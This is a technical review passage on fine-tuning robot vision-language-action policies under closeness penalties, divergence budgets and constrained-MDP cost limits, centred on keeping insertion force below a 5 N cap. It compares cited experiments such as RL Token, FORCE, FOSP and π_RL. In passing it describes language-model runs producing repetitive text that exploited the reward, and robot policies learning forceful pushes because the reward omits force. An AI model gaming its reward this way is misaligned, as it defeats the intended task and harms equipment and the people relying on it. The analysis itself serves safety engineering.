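The KL bound in the previous section gives the highest violation rate possible at a given divergence, while experiments could show how often fine-tuned policies actually break a limit. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence that staying near the pretrained policy stabilises learning, but most report only how often and how fast the robot finishes its task. One method, FOSP, counts collisions, and its robot had many during training.

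### How the systems stay near their starting point

One simple approach is to leave most of the policy unchanged during online training. Xu and colleagues first adapt their VLA to each task with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then freeze it. A small added network compresses the VLA's internal signals into one short vector, the "RL token" of the paper's title. Online training changes only two small networks, an actor that chooses the next ten actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The actor receives the VLA's proposal for those ten actions as an input, and the closeness penalty discourages it from departing from that proposal. To keep the actor from simply learning to copy the proposal, the system blanks it out half of the time during training.

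*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser anchor. (The name does not refer to contact force.) The method trains on 50 demonstrations per task, uses some robot attempts to correct the critic, and then starts full online learning. During online learning, half of each training batch comes from a buffer of expert actions, which the policy imitates. The other half comes from the policy's own attempts, from which it imitates the actions the critic rates highly. The KL penalty in the derivation measures distance from the current policy, so it limits the size of each update but not the total departure from the pretrained policy.

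The expert buffer in FORCE also stores every successful online attempt. If a hard push seats the plug, later training uses that push as an expert demonstration. An imitation term that draws on such a buffer could therefore reinforce a safety violation.

Many recent VLAs produce actions by flow matching, which refines random noise over several steps into a sequence of commands. The refinement is deterministic and the probability of the final action is hard to compute, so standard reinforcement learning doesn't apply directly. *π_RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise during the refinement, which makes the robot explore and makes the probability of each noisy step easy to calculate. It then trains the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits how far one update can move the policy from the version that gathered the latest data. The objective is expected return alone,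 with no term to keep the policy close to the pretrained one over many small updates.

Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, use a similar method on a smaller VLA with 450 million parameters. They freeze its backbone, which processes images and instructions, and train the part that generates actions, along with small adapter layers. They contribute a controller that adjusts exploration noise according to how familiar the situation is and how well the policy seems to be doing in it.

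| System | What keeps the policy near its start | Where it trained | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL Token | Frozen VLA; penalty on distance from its proposed actions | Real robot | Success at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65% |
| FORCE | Imitation of demonstrations and of its own successes | Simulation and real robot | Average success on six real tasks rose from 48.3% to 98.3%; imitation alone reached 45.0% |
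| π_RL | Limited size of each update | Simulation | Success on long tasks rose from 51.2% to 93.8% |
| Uncertainty-gated noise | Frozen backbone; limited updates; controlled noise | Simulation | Success was 65% before training and 56–59% late in training |

The π_RL figures that Yardımcı and Çoğurcu cite are for LIBERO, a set of simulated household manipulation tasks. The starting policy had learned from only a few demonstrations. On LIBERO's three other groups of tasks, fine-tuning raised success from 50–65 per cent to 98–99 per cent.

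### What they measured and how they protected the robot

The results in the table measure task performance and include no forces or violation counts. Xu and colleagues report success and successes per ten minutes, and Zhang and colleagues report success and the number of steps the robot needed. In both cases a person judged success.

The physical safeguards were also limited. On the RL Token robot, an operator decided when to hand control to the learning policy and could take over by remote control. The setup had no bounding box to restrict actions to a fixed range. Xu and colleagues mention this only to explain why HIL-SERL, a competing method that normally uses such a box, failed on their Ethernet task. FORCE ran without human intervention and used a soft gripper for some tasks. The gripper may have cushioned contact, but the FORCE paper doesn't present it as a safeguard. The paper recommends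 "standard safety constraints" in practical use but doesn't specify which ones its own experiments used.

Zhang and colleagues claim that their method "effectively maintains a safe exploration corridor". They argue that correcting the critic before online training prevents erratic motion. That is plausible, but their evidence is the success rate. The reward in FORCE is 10 for success, minus a small penalty for each time step and each movement of the gripper. It includes no penalty for force, so a fast, violent insertion receives a higher reward than a slow, gentle one.

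The USB task in FORCE is close to the connector case. Success rose from 60 to 100 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for imitation alone, and the average attempt fell from 42.7 steps to 16.0, or from 4.3 seconds to 1.6 at ten steps per second. The robot may have saved time by hesitating less and making fewer retries, which would probably be good for the connector. It may also have approached faster, which raises the impact force. Force readings could have settled this, but the paper reports none.

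Chen and colleagues train policies in simulation with photorealistic rendering, then transfer them to a real robot without further training. The rendering doesn't affect how stiff the simulated parts are, so a policy can recognise the real socket and still press too hard if the simulated one was softer.

### Closeness does stabilise learning

There is a strong case that staying close to the pretrained policy helps learning. RL Token did much worse without its closeness penalty because, as Xu and colleagues explain, the actor then has to search all possible ten-step action sequences, a 140-dimensional space, guided only by the critic's estimates. Those estimates are poor early in training.

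Another of their tests is more relevant to a hard limit. They kept the penalty but stopped giving the actor the VLA's proposal as an input. The policy drifted early in training, occasionally behaved in degenerate ways and put the hardware through many more failed attempts while it learned. It still reached the same final performance on the Ethernet task, so comparing only the finished policies would not have revealed the extra failures.

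FORCE is also meant to fix poor early estimates from the critic. A critic trained only on demonstrations has no data from the situations the robot reaches by itself, so its first online corrections can destroy skills the policy already had. When Zhang and colleagues left out the stage that corrects the critic, performance fell as soon as online training began, and a simulated cube-stacking task took 28,000 steps instead of 18,000 to reach 80 per cent success.

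Yardımcı and Çoğurcu measured forgetting task by task in one policy trained on seven tasks together. They called a task collapsed when its success fell below half its starting level. They compared a fixed amount of exploration noise, an amount set by a small learned network, and their own controller, with three training runs each. The figures below are averages over the last five evaluations of each run.

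| Exploration noise | Success in each run | Tasks collapsed, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 32%, 47%, 51% | 4, 1, 0 |
| Learned | 32%, 17%, 26% | 4, 6, 5 |
| Uncertainty-gated | 59%, 56%, 59% | 0, 0, 0 |

The average amount of noise was nearly the same in all three cases, so the controller didn't succeed simply by exploring less. Lowering the fixed amount of noise didn't help reliably. At the lowest setting, one run kept all seven tasks and another lost two. Each method had only three runs, and the difference between fixed and gated noise isn't statistically significant when each run counts as one observation. No method beat the starting policy, and the controller preserved skills but added none on average.

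Rounding unintentionally limited how much fine-tuning changed the policy. The standard recipe stores the network's weights in a 16-bit format, which rounds away very small changes, so 96 per cent of the weights in the action-generating part stayed identical over three rounds of training. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu repeated one gated-noise run and one fixed-noise run with a 32-bit copy of the weights that preserves small changes. The weights moved three to four times as far, and success fell from 59 to 28 per cent with gated noise and from 32 to 9 per cent with fixed noise. The learning rate was probably too high for the more precise format, so these results don't show that all weight changes are harmful.

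How far the weights move doesn't by itself explain which skills a policy keeps. In the 16-bit runs, the weights moved by similar small amounts whether a policy could still do all its tasks or had lost most of them. A small change in the weights can damage an important skill, much as violations can rise even when the divergence is small.

Staying close to the pretrained policy also limits improvement. Xu and colleagues compared their method on the Ethernet task with DSRL, which changes only the noise that a frozen VLA starts from and so limits the policy to actions the VLA could already produce. DSRL trained stably and succeeded about as often, but its insertions were much slower. An engineer who keeps the policy closer to the pretrained one to protect the connector may therefore lose much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

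The noise controller raises a different problem for a force cap because it adds the most noise in unfamiliar situations where the policy's predicted performance is poor, on the reasoning that the policy must explore to learn there. A plug jammed at an odd angle is such a situation, and a random extra push is most dangerous there. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu write that noise matters most at contact and that they would like a controller to be cautious there, but theirs cannot detect contact.

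### A policy trained to be safe before fine-tuning

*FOSP* ("fine-tuning offline safe policy"; Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) starts with a policy that has already learned about safety offline, meaning from recorded data only. Each time step in that data carries a cost as well as a reward. The method learns a world model, a network that predicts the resulting state, reward and cost from a camera image and an action. The policy can then practise on predicted sequences without moving the robot.

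During offline training, the policy maximises reward subject to two conditions: its expected future cost should be zero, and its KL divergence from the policy that produced the data should stay below a limit. Another network estimates $u$, the probability that the policy will cause a violation at some point after the current state. Training mainly follows reward when $u$ is low and mainly reduces cost when $u$ is high. The algorithm enforces the zero-cost condition through penalty weights that adjust during training, and nothing blocks an action that breaks it. Cao and colleagues call this condition a hard constraint, but they also state that their approach satisfies safety constraints in expectation, which is weaker than a hard limit in the sense used here.

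Cao and colleagues warn that continuing to train this policy online usually reduces both performance and safety, for two main reasons. First, the policy has to improve its reward while satisfying both the safety conditions and the closeness condition, and these demands conflict. Second, the situations it encounters online differ from the recorded data, so the world model predicts them less accurately. If the model underestimates the danger of an action, the policy learns to treat that action as safe.

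Their alternative, called policy expansion, freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. At each state both policies propose an action. Each proposal gets a score,

$$\tilde Q(s,a)=\frac{Q(s,a)}{Q_{\max}}-\frac{Q_c(s,a)}{C_{\max}},$$

where $Q$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted future reward and cost, and $Q_{\max}$ and $C_{\max}$ are their largest possible values. The robot executes a proposal with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ controls how strongly the choice favours the higher score. The KL limit disappears from online training, and the frozen policy takes over its role as the link to earlier behaviour.

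This arrangement lets the robot fall back on its earlier behaviour while the new policy is still poor. It doesn't impose a limit, because a high predicted reward can outweigh a high predicted cost. The choice is also random, so with $\alpha=0.1$, a value chosen for illustration, a proposal that scores 0.1 lower than the other still has a 27 per cent chance of being executed. If both policies propose a hard push, the robot will execute one of them.

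### Reward and cost before and after fine-tuning

The simulated tests used five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which a small robot moves through an area with hazards. The robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push an object using only camera images, and each contact with a hazard added to the episode's cost. Cao and colleagues compared FOSP with two methods that also use world models: SafeDreamer, which accounts for cost but lacks policy expansion, and DreamerV3, which uses only reward. Each entry gives the value before and after online fine-tuning, averaged over five runs.

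| Task | FOSP reward | FOSP cost | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | DreamerV3 reward | DreamerV3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 → 21.5 | 1.4 → 0.2 | 12.7 → 19.2 | 1.5 → 0.02 | 17.4 → 25.8 | 82.3 → 85.1 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 → 18.1 | 9.5 → 2.1 | 8.9 → 10.7 | 10.2 → 4.5 | 15.1 → 20.8 | 167.7 → 157.9 |
| PointPush1 | 4.0 → 13.2 | 18.1 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 10.3 | 17.8 → 0.12 | 2.3 → 14.6 | 30.9 → 26.3 |
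| PointGoal2 | 8.1 → 13.5 | 7.5 → 0.23 | 3.6 → 12.7 | 8.6 → 0.3 | 9.5 → 18.9 | 367.1 → 290.2 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 → 14.5 | 1.6 → 0.07 | 6.9 → 9.8 | 0.7 → 0.09 | 16.7 → 24.1 | 231.0 → 287.9 |

The DreamerV3 results show most clearly that better task performance does not imply better safety. Fine-tuning raised DreamerV3's reward on every task, by about 70 per cent on average, but its average cost barely changed and rose on two of the five tasks. FOSP and SafeDreamer both reduced their costs greatly, and their final costs are similar except on the button task. Most of the improvement in safety therefore seems to come from training on cost. FOSP's main advantage over SafeDreamer is higher reward at a similarly low cost. When Cao and colleagues removed policy expansion, the transition from offline to online training became less stable, so the frozen policy does help.

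The method was also tested on a real Franka arm, which had to reach a target without touching obstacles. The offline data consisted of 200 recordings of people steering the arm, including 50 in which it touched an obstacle. The online tasks changed the shape of the obstacles, changed the target, or added obstacles. Each percentage below comes from 20 tests.

| Task | Success before / during / after | Tests with a collision before / during / after |
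|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% / 45% / 65% | 50% / 40% / 20% |
| 2 | 30% / 35% / 60% | 50% / 45% / 30% |
| 3 | 20% / 40% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 20% |

Fine-tuning made the arm considerably safer, reducing collisions from 32 of 60 tests beforehand to 14 of 60 afterwards. But the arm also collided in 25 of 60 tests during fine-tuning, all of which count as failures under a hard limit. These counts contradict the claim in the paper's appendix that the method "can learn with zero constraint violations".

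Before fine-tuning, the policy also collided in about half of its tests when the obstacles or the target changed, even though it had been trained to avoid obstacles. A reference policy's safety record can be a poor guide to its safety on a new part, and penalizing departures from that policy can't correct this.

In simulation, Cao and colleagues also found that increasing the share of safe recordings made the policy more aggressive, and it often broke the constraints, while increasing the share of unsafe ones made it too cautious. They attribute this to the world model, which can't predict costs accurately if it has seen too few examples of one kind. Demonstrations of connector insertion would normally be almost all safe, so a method like FOSP might need recordings in which somebody exceeds the force cap, perhaps on scrap parts, to learn what excessive force looks like.

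### How far this evidence reaches for a force cap

These experiments support using closeness to make fine-tuning faster and more stable, and they suggest that training on cost reduces violations on average. None of them reports results in newtons, so they provide no estimate of how often an online policy would exceed 5 N. FOSP comes nearest, but its real-robot cost is 1 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Insertion requires contact, so a useful cost would have to distinguish gentle contact from excessive force.

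Completing a task doesn't show that the robot did it safely. In 40 of the 200 recordings for the Franka arm, the arm reached its target but also touched an obstacle. A robot can also fit a connector into its socket by pushing hard enough to crack the housing.

A direct test would start several training runs from the same pretrained policy, vary only the strength of the closeness penalty, and record the peak force of every attempt from the beginning of training. Xu and colleagues ran 400 to 1,000 training episodes per task, enough to detect frequent violations. If 1,000 independent attempts produced no violations, the average rate over training would probably be below 0.3 per cent. That would be encouraging, but at that rate a factory that makes 10,000 insertions a day could still break up to 30 connectors daily.

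## Does a strict budget on divergence do better than a penalty?

With a closeness penalty, an engineer picks the weight $\beta$, and training determines how far the policy moves. With a divergence budget, the engineer picks the largest acceptable divergence, $\delta$, and training looks for the highest reward within it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\delta .$$

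*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this form to analyse the fine-tuning of language models, and *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) uses it to improve robot policies.

A budget has a safety advantage over a penalty. If it covers whole episodes, the data-processing inequality's bound on violations holds whatever the reward is, so the engineer doesn't need to know how much the robot could gain by pressing too hard. But the bound protects the connector during training only if every policy that runs on the robot is within the budget.

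### Keeping a policy within its budget

One method turns $\beta$ into a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training itself adjusts. After each change to the policy, the algorithm measures the divergence and updates the weight,

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \beta+\eta\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}-\delta]\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy is over budget and falls while there is room to spare.

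Simsir and Oguz apply this to a frozen policy that turns random noise into robot actions. A small network shifts the noise before it reaches the policy, and the multiplier limits the average squared shift. The divergence is roughly half of that average, so their usual limit of 0.35 corresponds to about 0.18 nat per decision. In a simulated running task, DSRL, which chooses the noise freely, drifted to extreme noise values and its performance fell. The constrained version stayed near the noise used in pretraining. Simsir and Oguz also ran their method on a real Franka arm, but the network had learned its shifts in simulation.

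Their limit applies to the average divergence over stored states, so the policy can still change a lot in the states where changes matter most. If the plug touches the socket in 5 per cent of those states, the policy could stay unchanged in the other 95 per cent and diverge by 3.5 nats per decision during contact. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), a paper on language models, instead gives each training example its own budget, with smaller budgets for high-risk examples. A robot could similarly use a smaller budget near contact if it could recognise the risky states.

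A multiplier doesn't always hold the divergence at its target. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (Dong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the KL term is just added to the training loss, a strong signal from the critic can push the divergence far past the target. Their method adjusts the weight inside the process that refines noise into an action, and they prove that this weight then applies exactly to the divergence of the whole refinement path. That divergence is an upper limit on the divergence of the final actions.

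Relying on the critic is dangerous because the effect of its errors on the policy can grow exponentially. Dong and colleagues prove that if the critic's estimates are off by at most $e$, the best penalised policy changes by at most $\tfrac12(\exp(2e/\beta)-1)$ in total variation. For an error of 0.05, this limit is 5 per cent when $\beta=1$ and 86 per cent when $\beta=0.1$. On one simulated task, success under a fixed penalty weight fell from over 80 per cent to almost zero, while the method with a budget remained stable. Across 50 simulated tasks learned from recorded data, the budgeted method succeeded 68 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the best competitor. This is good evidence that a well-enforced budget stabilises learning, but none of these results concerns force.

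An older method steers the divergence towards a target. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, introduced it at OpenAI after noticing that training runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. Their controller is

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\left(1+0.1\cdot\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-\delta}{\delta},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)\right),$$

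where "clip" restricts the relative error to between −20 and 20 per cent. The weight can therefore change by at most 2 per cent per update, and doubling it takes 35 updates. A robot whose policy had suddenly diverged would keep working under too small a penalty during that time. The controller also lowers the weight whenever the divergence is below the target, which, as PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation explains, lets the model stray further from the reference. So $\delta$ acts as a target here, and the policy can pass it in either direction.

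Later experience with language models confirms that a target does not guarantee that divergence stays low. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still needed a rule for discarding runs that ended above 20 nats, because large divergences tended to accompany repetitive text that exploited the reward. In an experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward began to fall midway through training because the policy had moved so far that the KL term dominated. Developers can discard a language model's bad run with little harm, but a robot may have broken the connectors by the time its run is discarded.

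Trust regions instead limit the distance between the new policy and the previous one. *QUATRO* (2026) uses such a constraint for language models, and PPO's limit on each update has a similar purpose. This prevents sudden jumps but lets the total divergence accumulate. Suppose each update moves a Gaussian policy's mean command deeper by a tenth of a standard deviation, a divergence of 0.005 nat. After 100 updates, the mean has moved by ten standard deviations. The total divergence is then 50 nats, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. If the standard deviation is 0.05 mm, the mean command is now 0.5 mm deeper, which adds 40 N of force on steel.

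An action that the reference policy never takes stays impossible after any number of updates, provided that each new policy has a finite divergence from the previous one, with the new policy first in the formula. This does not help with Gaussian policies, which give every action a positive probability density.

Some developers move the reference on purpose. *DARA* (2026), a paper on advertising budgets, periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy and measures divergence from that. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does the same so that the policy can "depart meaningfully from the initial checkpoint". This helps a model learn to reason, but each replacement restarts the divergence budget and makes the original policy's safety record less relevant to the current policy.

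Zhang, Liu and colleagues also found an error in the KL term of GRPO, a popular training method for language models. An algorithm that trains on data from an older policy has to reweight them, but GRPO omits this weight from its KL term. Its gradient therefore doesn't match the penalty it is meant to apply. An engineer who relies on a budget should measure the divergence of the resulting policy separately.

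### When a penalty and a budget give the same policy

Suppose training with some $\beta$ finds the policy with the best penalised score, and its divergence is 0.1 nat. Any policy within 0.1 nat that earned more reward would have a better penalised score, which is impossible, so this policy is also the best one for a budget of 0.1 nat.

Conversely, for every budget, some $\beta\ge 0$ makes the best policy under the budget optimal under the penalty as well, because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and KL divergence is convex. Gölz and colleagues prove both directions for a single state, assuming the policy can be any distribution over actions. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on video generation, starts from the constrained form and uses a multiplier to reach the same exponential solution as the penalised form.

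The earlier example of the hard push shows how the two settings correspond. The reference policy has a 0.01 per cent probability of pressing hard, and pressing hard earns a reward 1 higher than pressing gently.

| Budget | Probability of a hard push at the optimum | Penalty weight $\beta$ with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 nat | 0.02% | 1.4 |
| 0.01 nat | 0.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.1 nat | 2.3% | 0.18 |
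| 1 nat | 15.5% | 0.13 |
| 5.7 nats | 69% | 0.10 |

The budget grows by a factor of about 140,000 from the first row to the last, while $\beta$ falls by a factor of 14. A modest error in $\beta$ therefore greatly changes the divergence, whereas an engineer who sets a budget chooses the divergence directly. If a hard push earned 10 more instead of 1, every $\beta$ in the table would be ten times as large, but the other two columns wouldn't change.

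However, a budget doesn't make the optimal policy any gentler than a penalty does. At a divergence of 5.7 nats, both the constrained and the penalised policies crack the housing in 69 per cent of attempts.

The equivalence can fail in practice for two reasons. First, it applies to fully trained policies, but the robot also has to run the partly trained ones. Second, it assumes that action probabilities can be chosen freely, but training changes the weights of a neural network, and reward and divergence are not generally linear or convex in those weights.

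### A problem that no fixed coefficient solves

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a simple example of how a penalty can fail without convexity. The task is to

$$\text{minimise } \cos x\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sin x\le\epsilon,\qquad 0\le x\le\pi/2,$$

for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. Cosine falls over this range while sine rises, so the best choice is the largest allowed $x$, which is $\arcsin\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=0.5$, this is $x=0.52$, where the cosine is 0.87.

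Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising $\cos x+c\sin x$ for a fixed $c\ge 0$. The second derivative, $-\cos x-c\sin x$, is negative, so the curve bends downwards and its lowest point is at one end. The value is 1 at $x=0$ and $c$ at $x=\pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1 and violates the constraint. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which satisfies the constraint but gives the worst possible cosine. If $c=1$, both ends are minima. When $\epsilon=0.5$, no coefficient gives the constrained solution $x\approx 0.52$, not even the correct Lagrange multiplier of 0.58.

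An adjustable multiplier can find the correct solution, but Ramirez and colleagues report that the plain update described above oscillates around that solution or gets stuck at one end. They had to add damping with a PI (proportional-integral) controller, which responds to the size of the current violation as well as the accumulated total. With enough damping, the method found the correct solution at every constraint level they tested. On a robot, each oscillation above the limit could break more parts, even if training eventually settled on a good policy.

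Choosing between the two ends at random with equal probability gives an average sine of 0.5, which meets the constraint on average, and an average cosine of 0.5, which is better than 0.87. The equivalence holds for distributions over actions because they can mix extreme choices in this way. But half of the draws have a sine of 1, twice the limit. If the sine were contact force, the robot would exceed the cap in half of its attempts while satisfying a constraint on the average.

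### Tuning, accountability and the objections

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalty coefficients take a lot of work to tune. A coefficient has no meaning by itself, its effect is hard to predict, and a value that works for one task may fail on another. For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that KL coefficients of 0 and 2 both performed poorly, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

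In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues required a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 values as fixed penalty coefficients, then used the same 20 as step sizes for updating a multiplier. None of the coefficients brought the average within one percentage point of the target, but 15 of the step sizes did. The multiplier's solution was 84 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for the closest penalised solution that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a suitable coefficient between 1 and 2.15.

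In another experiment, a network for recognising handwritten digits was allowed to keep at most half of its connections. Finding a penalty coefficient that came within one percentage point of this limit took seven training runs. The paper cites earlier work in which a constrained method needed only one. Training accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent at every coefficient, though, so overshooting the limit did almost no harm. Both problems are small, but they support the claim that a limit is easier to set directly than through a penalty.

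Their argument about accountability is also persuasive. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check, and relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. An inspector can check a force record against a limit of 5 N, but can't tell from $\lambda=0.3$ what the robot is supposed to do.

Ramirez and colleagues accept several objections to constraints. Penalties suit preferences that have no clear threshold, are simple to use and often work well enough. Constrained problems can be hard to solve because the algorithm estimates the constraint from noisy samples and may oscillate or diverge. Damping the oscillation adds more settings. A model can also meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. They reply that a fixed penalty has the same difficulties with noise and new data. This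 is a fair defence of constraints over penalties, but it also means that neither method guarantees a hard limit.

They recommend a multiplier mainly for problems without structure that training can exploit. When a problem has such structure, they advise building the limit in, for example by projecting each solution back into the allowed set or designing the network's output layer so that it can't produce a forbidden value. Training that starts within the limit then stays within it at every step.

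### A constraint that acts only on bad outputs

A strict budget also restricts harmless changes. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constraint for language models that acts only when an output goes wrong. After the model answers a question, the original reference model receives the question and the answer. It repeats a good answer word for word and corrects a faulty one with as few changes as possible. Training then makes the corrected answer more likely, but only if it earns more reward than the model's first answer.

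Ma and colleagues write their constraint as a limit on the distance from the refiner's output, but their code implements it as a penalty with a fixed weight. In their dialogue and programming experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the usual KL penalty stopped the model from improving beyond a certain point. Without any constraint, performance rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, reward kept rising while the divergence from the original model grew steadily. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they chose a learning rate at which training with the default KL penalty began to collapse, then tuned the KL coefficient to restore stability.

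Ma and colleagues also trained a smaller programming model and compared the refiner with DAPO, an established training method. The average share of problems solved on four tests rose from 25.2 per cent before training to 29.3 per cent with DAPO and 33.0 per cent with the refiner. They report a relative gain of 30.8 per cent over DAPO, but that figure compares the refiner with the model before training, and the relative gain over DAPO is about 13 per cent. Training took 26.3 hours with the refiner, 48 per cent longer than the 17.8 hours with DAPO.

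The idea wouldn't protect a connector, though it is appealing for robots because it leaves good behaviour alone. The refiner corrects an answer after the model has produced it, and a robot can't undo a push. The algorithm would also never correct a 30 N push that seats the plug if every successful insertion earned a reward of 1, because no correction could score higher.

### A strict limit on the wrong quantity

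The argument for constraints applies to the requirement itself, which in the connector case is a maximum force. A divergence budget strictly limits divergence but, like the closeness penalty, does not limit force.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, face a similar problem with language models. They want a model to express opposing views in chosen proportions, but standard training makes the favoured view dominate even with a KL penalty. They keep the penalty and add a separate constraint on the proportions. In their experiments, this moved the proportions closer to the target while reward on another measure improved.

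A tight budget can also stop a policy from becoming safer. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), language models that moved further from the reference during safety training, up to a threshold, kept more of their safety after later fine-tuning. On the robot, a divergence budget below 0.0095 nat would make it impossible to reduce violations from 1 per cent of episodes to 0.01 per cent.

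A budget small enough to serve as a force guarantee would leave almost no room to learn. As an earlier section showed, keeping a violation rate of 0.01 per cent from more than doubling requires a whole-episode budget of about 0.00004 nat. Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in one experiment, which is 200,000 times as large.

Such a small budget would also be hard to check. An algorithm that estimated the divergence from the probabilities of sampled actions would need about 50,000 episodes to reduce the standard error to the size of the budget. For Gaussian policies, an exact formula avoids most of this sampling error, but many VLAs have no such formula.

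The inequality that limits violations also limits success. With a budget of 0.00004 nat, a policy that succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts can reach at most 20.4 per cent. The improvement that Xu and colleagues achieved on their screw-driving task, from 20 to 65 per cent, requires a divergence of at least 0.48 nat, about 12,000 times the budget. A budget that large would allow violations in up to about 8 per cent of episodes. The policy might commit far fewer, but the budget couldn't guarantee it.

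Prinster and colleagues limit likelihood ratios, which is much less wasteful. If the largest allowed ratio is two, the violation rate can at most double, while success could still rise from 20 to 40 per cent. But the guarantee from either limit depends on the reference policy's violation rate, which engineers rarely know accurately.

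## Can a budget on expected cost keep every contact below the cap?

A divergence budget limits how far the policy moves, which is only loosely related to how hard the robot presses. A budget on cost limits the harm itself. The engineer defines a cost $c_t$, for instance 1 at every step where the force exceeds 5 N and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy with the highest return whose expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

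$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t\Big]\le d .$$

This is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) introduced in the first section. A robot with several limits, such as force, joint speed and torque, has a separate cost and budget for each.

The approach has two attractions. The policy can change freely as long as the force stays low, so safety doesn't have to limit learning. The engineer also needs no explicit model of the robot or the socket, because a force sensor supplies the cost directly. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this framework for VLAs because the framework's algorithms make no restrictive assumptions about dynamics and can learn from camera images. Methods from control theory can enforce a limit at every step, but most of them need an explicit model of the dynamics (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024,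 *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*), and few engineers could write an accurate one for a plug jammed at an angle.

### One training run

The standard method adds the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

Training alternates between improving the policy and updating $\lambda$, by the same rule as for a divergence budget but with the latest measured cost, $\hat J_C$:

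$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,[\hat J_C-d]\big).$$

In a simplified version of the connector task, an insertion has a cost of 1 if its force exceeds the cap and 0 otherwise. The budget is 0.01, which allows an average of one such insertion in a hundred. The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the algorithm updates it after every 20 insertions with step size $\eta = 0.1$. A hard push always exceeds the cap, but it seats the plug sooner, which earns 0.3 more reward because of discounting.

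At first $\lambda$ is zero, so excess force carries no penalty and the robot learns that pushing hard earns more reward. If it pushes hard in 4 of every 20 insertions, each update raises $\lambda$ by $0.1\times(0.20-0.01)=0.019$. Pushing hard remains worthwhile until $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3, which takes 16 updates, or 320 insertions with 64 violations. If the robot pushes hard every time, $\lambda$ passes 0.3 after only four updates, but with 80 violations. The multiplier is $\eta$ times the accumulated excess cost, so it can't reach 0.3 until the robot has broken the cap about 60 times, however those violations are spread out.

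When $\lambda$ is above 0.3, the policy starts to unlearn the hard push. Each clean batch then lowers $\lambda$ by 0.001, and once $\lambda$ falls below 0.3, a hard push again gains more reward than the penalty removes. Over the long run, about one insertion in a hundred breaks the cap, which is the rate the budget allows.

A step size of 1 would reduce the initial violations to about six, but $\lambda$ would then react strongly to noise. If the true violation rate were 2 per cent, twice the budget, two-thirds of batches would still contain no violation, so $\lambda$ would usually fall when it should rise, then jump after the next violation.

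The engineer could also start $\lambda$ at a high value. This penalises the first violations more heavily but doesn't prevent them, because the recorded cost is zero until a violation happens, and so is the penalty. The policy still has to push too hard some of the time to learn which pushes are too hard. Setting $\lambda$ too high also hurts learning. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a VLA inside a learned video simulator, tested several starting values on one task. The share of attempts that succeeded without a collision was 38 per cent when $\lambda$ started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, so $\lambda$ had few chances to adjust from a poor starting value. Fine-tuning on a real robot is usually short too.

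### Trying to reduce the overshoot

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to predict the cost of an update before making it. From data that the old policy gathered, the algorithm estimates the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is how much more future cost an action brings than the old policy's average in that state. It then accepts only a new policy that satisfies

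$$J_C(\pi_{\mathrm{old}})+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d$$

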